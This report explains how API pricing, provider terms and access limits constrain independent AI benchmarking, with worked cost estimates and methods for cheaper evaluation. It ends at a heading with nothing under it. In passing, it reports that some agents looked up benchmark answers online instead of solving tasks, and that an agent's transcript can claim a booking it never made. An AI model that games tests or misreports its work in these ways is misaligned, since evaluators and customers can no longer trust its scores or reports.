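# Cost, API Access and License Terms as Limits on Independent Benchmarking of AI Models

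## What an outside evaluator depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to measure and compare AI models. Some benchmarks resemble exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Others test practical work. In each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix a reported bug in a real piece of software. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use them to judge what the model can do. An independent evaluator, meaning a person or organization that the developer neither owns nor directs, can check those scores or measure things that the developer left out.

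Most of the strongest models run only on computers owned by their developer or a cloud company. Outsiders reach them through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets a program send text to the model and receive its answers. The company that runs the API, called the provider, sets the price, speed and terms of use, and can change or withdraw the model. An outside evaluator is therefore usually a customer of the company whose product it is testing.

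### How a run works

In the simplest benchmark run, a program sends tasks to the model, collects the answers, grades them and reports the share that are correct. For a multiple-choice question, grading means picking out the letter the model chose. For a programming task, the evaluator runs the model's code against a set of tests. Free-form answers need a human grader, or a second language model following a written marking guide.

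Models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and providers bill by the token. Many current models also write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Providers bill these reasoning tokens as output, although they often hide the text from the customer.

Much recent benchmarking concerns agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results. Software called a scaffold supplies the tools and instructions and runs the loop that returns each result to the model. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, found that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

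A rollout is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) logged 2.5 billion tokens over 21,730 rollouts. The average rollout was therefore about 115,000 tokens, or about as many words as a novel. Much of this is repetition, because a scaffold typically resends the record of all earlier steps to the model at each new step.

Grading an agent takes care because what it writes can differ from what it has done. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with a message that the flight is booked, but a sound grader checks the airline's database for the reservation.

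The same agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. Averaging the attempts gives a steadier score, and their spread measures consistency. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will pass three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³) and eight in a row about 10% of the time, although it is almost certain to pass at least one of the eight. The chance of at least one success matters to a programmer who needs one working solution and can discard the failures, while the chance of repeated success matters to an airline that has customers waiting.

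The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers to run a small part of the benchmark first, so that they find bugs before those bugs have cost much. It also recommends keeping the complete record of inputs and outputs, noting the model version, the provider and every setting, and reporting each score with its margin of uncertainty.

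### Who runs independent benchmarks

University researchers run some of the largest open comparisons. The leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues, for example, covered nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and the team released the logs of all its rollouts. Although the leaderboard was independent of developers, *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reported three errors in it. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive and added disclosures within five weeks.

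Among nonprofits, Epoch AI tests models already on sale, while METR is best known for examining models before release, with the developer's agreement. EquiStamp is a commercial tester that builds and runs evaluations to order. Journalists also run tests, usually small ones in which they put the same questions to several chatbots and check the answers. Demand for outside testing is growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid questions about the state of the science and the independence of the field.

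Governments have their own testing institutes. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but the work in their joint exercises can be divided unevenly. In a 2025 exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) start from this case to ask what independence requires.

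Their answer has three parts. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgment and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, money and access. They must have the practical means to run a test and repeat it. They must also be able to keep testing as new models replace old ones. An evaluator can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a group may publish whatever it likes but rely on free API use that the provider can end at will. If the provider ends it, the group loses its independence.

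### Downloadable models and API-only models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. Some developers publish them. An evaluator with powerful enough computers can download such an open-weight model, store a copy, run exactly the same model again next year, and look inside it, for instance at the probability it assigns to every possible next word. With a closed model, the evaluator sends text and gets text back, and the provider decides whether to show anything more.

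Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, work out which conclusions each kind of model can support. A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible. If it solves a problem once and anyone can verify the solution, nobody needs to know how the service produced it. They consider measuring a closed model's performance, or comparing two closed models, sound "only in principle". One reason is that the provider may alter or retire the model, so a later run would test something else. Another is that a closed service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, so the score measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

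How much the software around a model matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Customers buy the model and that software together, so they need a test of the two combined. A researcher who wants to explain why one model beats another is in a much worse position, because the better score may come from a filter or a hidden instruction rather than the model itself.

Open weights help only an evaluator who holds them. Many people lack the hardware and use open-weight models through somebody else's API, which removes most of the advantage. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models through different providers on the same benchmark, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports measurements made through a service from 30 May to 11 June 2026. It records that by 17 August the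 service no longer offered ten of the fifteen models named in the paper. One of the ten was the open-weight model gemma3:12b, which anyone with a copy of the weights can still run, but not through the service that produced the published numbers.

Outside evaluators cannot run the main commercial models on their own machines. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, and the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were available only by API. The researchers could have run the open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, themselves. They sent everything through one gateway instead, because otherwise half the models would have had the providers' default settings and the other half would not. That was a reasonable choice, but it means that evaluators who include closed models in a comparison may have to give up some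 of the control that makes open ones attractive.

### What the evaluator needs from the provider

A hypothetical university group has $10,000 to compare four commercial models on 300 agent tasks, with eight attempts per task, for a total of 9,600 rollouts. The group will use one scaffold for all four models, grade the outcomes automatically and publish a ranking with margins of uncertainty. None of the models has public weights, so every rollout goes through an API.

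The group needs the providers to offer an affordable price, enough throughput, a fixed model version, visible outputs, permission to test and freedom to publish the results.

If testing costs too much, an outside evaluator has to drop tasks, attempts or models, and may then be unable to distinguish a real difference between two models from chance variation. Even established testers make such cuts. Evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond between eight and 32 times and average the scores, but to save money, Epoch AI used only four runs in its comparison of providers. The gaps in testing are larger for agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 rollouts of 54 models from the benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and only nine of those models appear on every benchmark. The paper attributes such gaps to the expense of running agents.

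Throughput is the amount of work that a provider accepts from a customer per minute or per day. If it is too low, the run doesn't finish or fills with error messages that the grading program may count as wrong answers. Epoch AI's comparison deliberately scored errors as failures after three retries, and several providers of the model GLM-4.6 scored substantially lower because they had turned requests away. For its regular published results, Epoch AI clears such errors before reporting a score. Testers who examine models before release also face a deadline. Some of them told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also describes testing periods of days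 rather than weeks.

The group also needs each model to stay the same from the first rollout to the last. If the provider changes it midway, the score averages results from two different models and doesn't describe either one. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. The model also needs to remain available and unchanged after publication so that others can repeat the test. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that commercial models made up 77.7% of the citations of language models in the biomedical literature, and OpenAI's alone accounted for 65.7% of the mentions in scope. When one company retires its models, it can make a large body of published work impossible to repeat.

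An outside evaluator needs to see a model's outputs to check how a score came about. When the provider hides part of what the model wrote, a shortcut or a fault in the test can pass for a genuine success or failure. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read their logs and found two problems that the final scores alone would not have revealed. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a public site for models and datasets, instead of solving the task. One scaffold had also leaked test material to the agent, and the researchers excluded its results after spending a significant sum on the runs.

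The provider's terms of service determine what an outside group is permitted to test. Without permission, the group may lose its account halfway through or leave out risky-looking tasks in advance, and either way the published scores cover less than the benchmark's name suggests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how companies, by writing and enforcing their terms to deter misuse, unintentionally make good-faith researchers fear suspension or legal action for the same kinds of requests. A group testing agents on computer break-ins has much more to worry about than one testing them on airline bookings.

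Finally, the group must be free to publish what it finds. If a provider can block unfavorable results, readers see mostly favorable ones and overrate the models. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organizations, asks that outside evaluators working inside AI companies keep full editorial control, be open about their methods, findings and access, and receive no payment that depends on what they find. A result can still be credible when a company under test has helped the evaluator, if readers know about the help. In Epoch AI's comparison of providers, the gateway service OpenRouter paid for the experiments run on its own platform, and Epoch AI disclosed the sponsorship, kept editorial control and published the faults it found there. Testers who need a developer's consent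 for each new model have less freedom because, as a former METR researcher told Axios, they have to stay on the company's good side.

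## Estimating what a benchmark run will cost

Providers publish their API prices per million tokens, so an evaluator can work out most of the bill for a benchmark run in advance. Text that the model writes costs more than text it reads, often five times as much. Many providers also give a large discount on cached input, which is text that they processed for the same customer a short while ago and kept ready for reuse. The whole bill comes to:

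*total = tasks × attempts × (fresh input tokens × price + cached input tokens × price + output tokens × price) + grading + machines*

The token counts are averages for one attempt at one task. Grading costs cover any human or language-model graders, and machine costs cover renting the computers on which agents run commands, test software or train models. A short program can grade a multiple-choice exam, and the exam requires no rented computers, so nearly all the money goes on tokens.

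The evaluator chooses the number of tasks and attempts and can look up the prices. The number of tokens per attempt is harder to know, because it depends on the model, its settings and the scaffold. A trial on a small sample of tasks gives a first estimate, but it will be too low if the sample misses the few tasks on which an agent keeps repeating itself without progress until it reaches its step limit. A careful budget therefore includes the worst case as well. Step limits vary widely. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks commercial models, allows up to 500 steps per task on one of its tests of office work and 50 on another.

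### Reasoning and repeated input

On question-and-answer benchmarks, a model that reasons can cost far more to test than one that doesn't. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports what Artificial Analysis spent in 2025 on a set of seven benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, produced about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced more than 44 million tokens and cost $2,767. o1 produced eight times as many tokens but cost 25 times as much, so it also cost more per token. In all, Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 on more than 80 models without reasoning.

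Many developers now offer an effort setting that lets customers choose how much a model reasons. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. Output rose from 13.1 million tokens at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest, and the score rose from 58 to 66. An evaluator who uses a trial run at the lowest setting to estimate the output of a run at the highest could underestimate it by a factor of about eleven.

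The highest setting can cost more without improving the score. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a score of 50 at the second-highest setting and 49 at the highest, which cost about 20% more per task.

With agents, most of the tokens are input, because the scaffold resends the whole transcript at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each call adds G tokens to the transcript, an agent that makes n calls sends this many input tokens in total:

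*nP + G × n(n − 1)/2*

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that takes twice as many steps on a long task sends almost four times as much text. Long tasks are common. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by George Cameron of Artificial Analysis, gives a range of 20 to 100 turns per agent task.

### A worked bill

The university group with $10,000, four models and 300 agent tasks can now estimate the cost of its run. Suppose each task takes 20 calls, the first prompt has 5,000 tokens, each call adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, and the model writes 1,000 tokens per call. The agent then sends 20 × 5,000 + 2,000 × 190 = 480,000 input tokens per task and receives 20,000 output tokens.

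Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5 at its release in June 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). At those prices, one task costs $4.80 for input and $1.00 for output, or $5.80 in total. One pass through the 300 tasks costs $1,740. Eight passes cost $13,920, which is more than the whole budget for all four models.

Caching cuts this by about two thirds. Anthropic charged $12.50 per million tokens to write text into the cache, a quarter more than for fresh input, and $1 per million to read it back. Over the 20 calls, the agent sends 43,000 new tokens (5,000 in the first call and 2,000 in each of the next 19) and resends 437,000. Writing to the cache costs about 54 cents, reading from it costs about 44 cents, and output still costs $1.00. The task now costs about $1.97, and eight passes cost about $4,740.

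Prices have fallen since. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists cache reads at $0.20 per million tokens. The last row of the table below assumes that cache writes still cost 25% more than uncached input.

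| Model and method | One task | 300 tasks, once | 300 tasks, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no caching | $5.80 | $1,740 | $13,920 |
| Fable 5, with caching | $1.97 | $592 | $4,740 |
| Fable 5.2, no caching | $4.64 | $1,392 | $11,136 |
| Fable 5.2, with caching | $1.32 | $395 | $3,160 |

The group's budget allows an average of $1.04 for each of its 9,600 rollouts. If the group includes Fable 5.2 with caching, it has about 95 cents per rollout left for the other three models. It can stay within that amount by using cheaper models, but it has no money set aside for mistakes, grading or a second try.

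These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. At Fable 5's prices with caching, a task with 40 calls costs about $4.71 and a task with 100 calls about $17.73. Without caching, the 100-call task costs $109. More reasoning also raises the cost. If the model writes 5,000 tokens per call instead of 1,000, and the scaffold leaves the extra reasoning out of later prompts, the cost of the 20-call task with caching triples to $5.97. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of the extra reasoning, because it applies only to input.

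Caching can also fail, because a provider keeps cached text for a limited time. Franzen's list of Anthropic's prices has separate rates for five minutes and one hour. If the cache expires while an agent waits for a program to finish, the agent has to write its whole transcript into the cache again. If this happened at every call in the worked example, the task would cost $7.00, more than it would cost without caching.

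### What evaluators have paid

Kapoor and colleagues spent $40,000 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or about $1.84 for each of its 21,730 rollouts, which is close to the worked example with caching. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the cost of running one agent through one of the leaderboard's benchmarks ranges from 12 cents to $2,829. The highest figure, which leaves out any caching discount, is for GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant has to answer with the help of tools. The cheapest agent on GAIA cost $7.80.

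On some benchmarks, the hardware costs about as much as the model's tokens. MLE-Bench, OpenAI's test of machine-learning engineering, gives agents 75 competitions from the website Kaggle and 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One attempt at every competition takes 1,800 processor hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. OpenAI's o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brings Hugging Face's estimate of the total to roughly $5,500.

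Grading can cost more than running the model being tested. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a language model grades its work against 8,316 criteria. The agent's API use costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in all. Grading with OpenAI's small o3-mini model adds $66 per paper, bringing the whole evaluation to about $9,500. Grading with the stronger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, which is twice the cost of running the agent.

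Long tasks are expensive even when a program scores them. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models three times each on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of two to 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $89.90 per attempt, or about $9,700 for its 108 attempts. GPT-5.5 came close to Opus's best scores at $16.50 per attempt, and LongCat-2.0 cost $3.90. To compare the models on equal terms, the study priced all input at the full rate, so a customer with a working cache would pay less. The whole evaluation cost about $100,000 in model time, including further experiments on scaffolds and on whether agents benefit from earlier attempts.

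Benchmarking could be expensive even before it involved agents. Stanford researchers published HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, in 2022. API charges ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and the total for 30 models was roughly $100,000, including computing for open models.

| Run | Cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven benchmarks, GPT-4o, 2025 | $109 | One model | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
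| Seven benchmarks, o1, 2025 | $2,767 | One model | *Benchmarking Costs Climb* |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | $4 to $1,600 | One agent, 50 software problems | Hugging Face |
| GAIA | $7.80 to $2,829 | One agent, all questions | Hugging Face |
| MLE-Bench | About $5,500 | One agent, 75 competitions, with machines | Hugging Face |
| PaperBench | About $9,500 | One agent, 20 papers, with grading | Hugging Face |
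| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | About $40,000 | Nine models on nine benchmarks, one attempt per task | Hugging Face |
| 36 research and engineering tasks | About $100,000 | Seven models, three attempts per task, and further experiments | Li and colleagues |

### How the scaffold changes the bill

A scaffold determines how many steps an agent may take and how much of each web page or file goes into the prompt, so the same model can cost far more to run in one scaffold than in another. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 study by Exgentic in which the most expensive agent configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

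Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 website tasks, the scaffold Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and reached 40% accuracy, while SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and reached 42%. The runs used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold gap in cost doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold alone. Another comparison in the Hugging Face article covers six leading agents on 300 business tasks. The most accurate configurations cost 4.4 to 10.8 times as much as alternatives with comparable practical performance.

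An evaluator who borrows a cost figure from another run needs to know which scaffold, effort setting and token limit produced it. Without those details, an estimate based on a published figure for the same model and benchmark could be off by a factor of ten or more. The same details help readers judge a ranking, because a model may have scored poorly in a scaffold that was cheap to run but didn't suit the model.

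### Reading published cost figures

Artificial Analysis publishes cost figures for most important new models, which are a convenient starting point for a budget but easy to misread. When Fable 5 came out, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, in The Decoder, reported that a full run of the Intelligence Index cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8. One benchmark in the index, Humanity's Last Exam, accounted for about $2,200, including requests that a safety fallback had passed to another model.

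A week after that release, Artificial Analysis changed the index. It upgraded three benchmarks, removed one and began accounting for cached input in the cost of a run. A total from before 16 June 2026 therefore can't be compared with a later one, even for the same model. Artificial Analysis also introduced a cost per task, which was $3.25 for Fable 5, $1.78 for Opus 4.8 and $0.99 for GPT-5.5.

Costs per task on the Artificial Analysis index are comparable only within one version of the index. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, which has new and harder tests of coding and science. The same model then cost $13.04 per task, though Anthropic hadn't raised its prices. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task, GPT-6 Astra $6.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol $1.27, all at maximum effort, although their scores were within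 four points of one another.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives a cost of $26.54 per task for the newest model in the series. This is double the figure for Fable 5.1, even though Anthropic had cut its token prices by 20%. The new figure comes from version 5.0.1, which lists the same nine benchmarks as version 5.0, so the increase is some evidence that the newer model costs more to test.

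The cost per task of $26.54 is a weighted average, so multiplying it by the 5,156 questions and tasks in the nine benchmarks gives a misleading total of about $137,000. More than half of the items are short factual questions from a single benchmark that has only 15% of the weight, while the long agent tasks are few but count for much more.

The token counts give a better estimate of the total. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million output tokens, which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. It processed 28.3 billion input tokens, which would cost about $226,000 at full price or about $5,700 if all of them came from the cache. The total bill was therefore between $17,000 and $237,000, probably much nearer the lower figure because most of an agent's input is repeated text. A group that ran the same tests with a broken cache could pay several times as much for the same scores.

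Artificial Analysis calculates its cost per task by multiplying token prices by tokens used. An outside group would also have to pay for the models that grade the answers and the rented machines on which agents work, which this figure leaves out. The figure also only approximates what Artificial Analysis paid, because it bases the cached share of the input on a live measurement of each model's typical rate instead of the rate during its own run.

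### Why tests cost more while AI gets cheaper

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond required OpenAI's o3 and cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question. The cost of running all 198 questions fell from about $59 to 8 cents.

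Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the prices at the time, so their estimate includes the extra tokens that reasoning models write. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, of a fall between ninefold and 900-fold per year, tracked the price per token and so missed them. The evidence is weakest for programming, where the main estimate on SWE-bench Verified rests on 13 data points and has a margin of error wide enough to include no fall at all.

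In the same data, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose by between threefold and 18-fold per year. This cost can rise while the price of a fixed score falls, because the fixed score can be reached with whichever model does so most cheaply, while testing the frontier requires running the latest record-setting model, which tends to be larger and to reason at greater length. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the price of running a model falls tenfold, but the next 1% of improvement takes 100 times as much running, so the best available result costs ten times as much as before. Their estimate of the rise is rough, since only a handful of models set records on each benchmark.

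Fable 5.1 cost more to run than Fable 5 despite a price cut. Anthropic reduced the price of reading from the cache by 75%, which Artificial Analysis calculated would save about $1.40 per index task. But the model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and its cost per task rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76.

Evaluators can't escape the rising costs by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of closed models almost never change a model's token price once it is on sale. Savings come from new models that match the old ones for less money. For example, six weeks after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 equaled Fable 5's score at 26% lower cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). Customers who wanted that level of performance could save money by switching, but an evaluator studying Fable 5 still had to pay its prices and now had another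 model to test.

Waiting also makes results less useful. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that reasoning models do better when more money is spent running them, so an expensive test today can show what will soon be cheap and widely available. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars per year. Without that spending, society would lose much of its warning of what new models will make possible. The warning period may be short, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance, by about 66% in a quarter according to Roodman and Bye.

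### Who can't afford to test

According to Hugging Face, university groups, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts per paper, would cost more than $150,000. Because many groups couldn't afford the full benchmark, OpenAI made a smaller version that skips running the code. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times instead of once would cost about $320,000.

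Gundlach and colleagues connect these costs to the rise of private testing firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to test many new models. They consider the firms valuable but note that they publish only part of their data. Historical prices and the costs of individual benchmarks, which other evaluators need to budget, are often hidden or hard to find.

Almost anyone can afford to benchmark a cheap model. At June 2026 per-task costs, $10,000 would pay for about 250,000 index tasks on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 4 cents each, but only about 5,600 on Claude Opus 4.8 and about 3,100 on Fable 5. A small group can therefore measure an inexpensive model very precisely but may get only a rough result for the top-ranked models.

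## Reducing the cost without spoiling the result

An evaluator whose estimated costs exceed the budget can pay less for the same requests, reuse results someone else paid for, or run less of the benchmark. Running less usually saves the most but also changes what the score measures.

### Cheaper requests and published results

The safest saving is a batch discount. The customer submits many requests at once, and the provider answers them when it has spare capacity, typically within a day and for about half the normal price. The model and the questions stay the same, so the score should too. Batches suit exams, where every question is independent, and grading, where all the answers already exist. At half price, grading PaperBench with o1 would cost about $8,300 instead of $16,600. Agents are a poor fit because each call depends on the result of the one before it, so a task with 20 calls could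 take 20 days.

Evaluators can also avoid paying for a run that somebody else has published. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist who each pay to test overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks. Most of them publish only one accuracy figure, which the others can't build on. Hugging Face argues that using each result from the expensive benchmarks twice would save more money than all the techniques for shrinking benchmarks combined.

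*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared file format for benchmark results. Each record covers one run and has fields for who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, the settings and the scoring method. A second file can hold every prompt, answer and individual score. Converters translate the logs of three common testing programs into the format. By May 2026, the public collection held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Rerunning these tests would cost an estimated hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

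Published scores can look comparable when they aren't. LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because two testing programs ran the exam differently. The shared format has fields for such details, but contributors often can't fill them in. In 98% of the records, the service or software that ran the model is unknown. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

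Problems with published results are easier to find when individual answers are available. When Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, they found that some official scores were zero because the recorded answers were empty. On another test, the same instructions selected different questions in the rerun. A published log can therefore replace a new run only if it includes the answers, the settings and the exact model version. A newly released model has no logs to reuse, but logs from older models can help an evaluator choose which tasks to give it.

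### Testing fewer questions

Researchers first learned to shrink benchmarks that consist of questions. HELM ranked models on about 65,000 examples from 16 areas. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, resampled the results of 37 models to find out what the ranking depended on. Leaving out whole areas changed it a lot, while leaving out examples within each area hardly changed it. They used this finding to design Flash-HELM, which spends little on weak models:

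1. Test the new model on a sample of 20 examples and calculate its rank.
2. Work out the best rank it could plausibly have, given the margin of error for a sample of that size.
3. If even that rank is too low to justify a larger sample, stop and report the result.
4. Otherwise, repeat the process with 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, then all of them.

Flash-HELM drops models near the bottom of the ranking early and gives the full test only to candidates for the top places. On seven models held out of the analysis, it came close to the full ranking with up to 200 times less computing.

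The savings were so large partly because the method didn't require much precision. For models ranked 20th or lower, it allowed an error of four places. Neighboring models often swapped places even when the researchers used every example, so the full benchmark couldn't reliably identify the best model either.

*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates the full score from a small fixed set of questions. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the procedure, which starts with a table of which questions earlier models answered correctly. A clustering program sorts the questions into 100 groups, putting together those that the same models tended to get wrong. The evaluator keeps the most typical question from each group, weights it by the group's share of the benchmark, and tests new models on only these 100 questions.

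Item response theory, a method from the design of school and university exams, then predicts how the model would do on the rest. It gives each question a difficulty *b* and a value *a* for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a model with ability *θ*, the prediction is:

*chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))*

According to Hugging Face, tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. The evaluator finds the ability level that best fits the model's 100 answers and uses it to predict the model's answers to the other questions. Other researchers reduced the Open LLM Leaderboard from 29,000 examples to 180.

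Simple random samples often work nearly as well. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) found that they usually give a result close to that of the full benchmark but occasionally produce a large error. Its method, BestRand, draws many random subsets and uses a few test models to choose the best. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these techniques, notes that sampling by a simple rule costs little to set up. Methods that rely on earlier models' answers cost more and can go wrong when a new model fails on different questions from its predecessors.

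### Why agent benchmarks shrink less

Hugging Face reports that question sets can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still preserve model rankings, while agent benchmarks can shrink by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Much of the difference arises because agent benchmarks start with fewer tasks. Shrinking HELM's 65,000 examples by a factor of 200 leaves 325, but the same reduction would leave only one or two of the university group's 300 agent tasks. An agent's result can also change between attempts, so each task gives less certain information. And because results depend on the scaffold as well as the model, past runs are less useful for predicting how a new agent will perform.

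*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends keeping only the tasks on which earlier agents had a success rate between 30% and 70%. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail can't distinguish between them. In item response theory, the information from a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. That product is 0.25 for a task with a 50% success rate and only about 0.05 for one with a 95% success rate.

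The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. It cut Online Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 95, saving a median of $189 per run. Ndzomga compared the rankings from the filtered and full benchmarks using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.87, while for random subsets of the same size it fell as low as 0.54.

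The filter preserved rankings much better than scores. Estimates of an agent's full score became unreliable when its scaffold was new, so Ndzomga advises publishing only the ranking. The method also needs five to ten full runs before it can start, and it failed on the science benchmark SciCode, where only four of 65 tasks were in the middle range. After a big jump in ability, tasks that were moderately hard for older agents can be too easy for a new one, so Ndzomga recommends a full run in that case. This limits the savings for outside evaluators, who often want to test the models that have made such a jump.

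### Stopping a run early

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the cost of each task instead of the number of tasks. It stops an agent once its result has become predictable. In one example, an agent fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. Stopping it at step 23 would have given the same result for roughly half the cost. An agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error message is just as predictable.

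EarlyEval trains two small classifiers on other agents' past runs of the same benchmark. One estimates the chance that the current run will succeed, and the other the chance that it will fail. Their inputs are the agent's behavior, the text of its actions and error messages, and, if the benchmark has a published solution, the overlap between that solution and the agent's work. When either estimate passes a set threshold, the software ends the run and records the predicted result. The classifiers take under a millisecond per step, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

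The researchers tested the method on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks, always training the classifiers without any runs from the agent under test. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% threshold, it stopped about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of those correctly. It saved 26% of steps, 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens. Agents' scores changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and three of the 16 agents moved by one place in the ranking. With a 75% threshold, it saved 63% of steps, but scores changed by an average of 4.1 points.

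The method was less effective on the other two benchmarks. On Toolathlon, a test of tool use, it almost never detected a success early, so nearly all the savings came from predicted failures. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, its predictions of success were right only 69% of the time for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

Stopping only the runs that appear to be failing can lower a score but never raise it, because some of those agents would have recovered. Strong agents may lose more than weak ones. In one TerminalBench experiment, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold, one of the top three agents, lost 4.6 points. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping during agent development and full runs for any score meant for publication. An outside evaluator can stop trial runs early but would have to justify doing so in a published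 comparison.

### Limiting steps and reasoning

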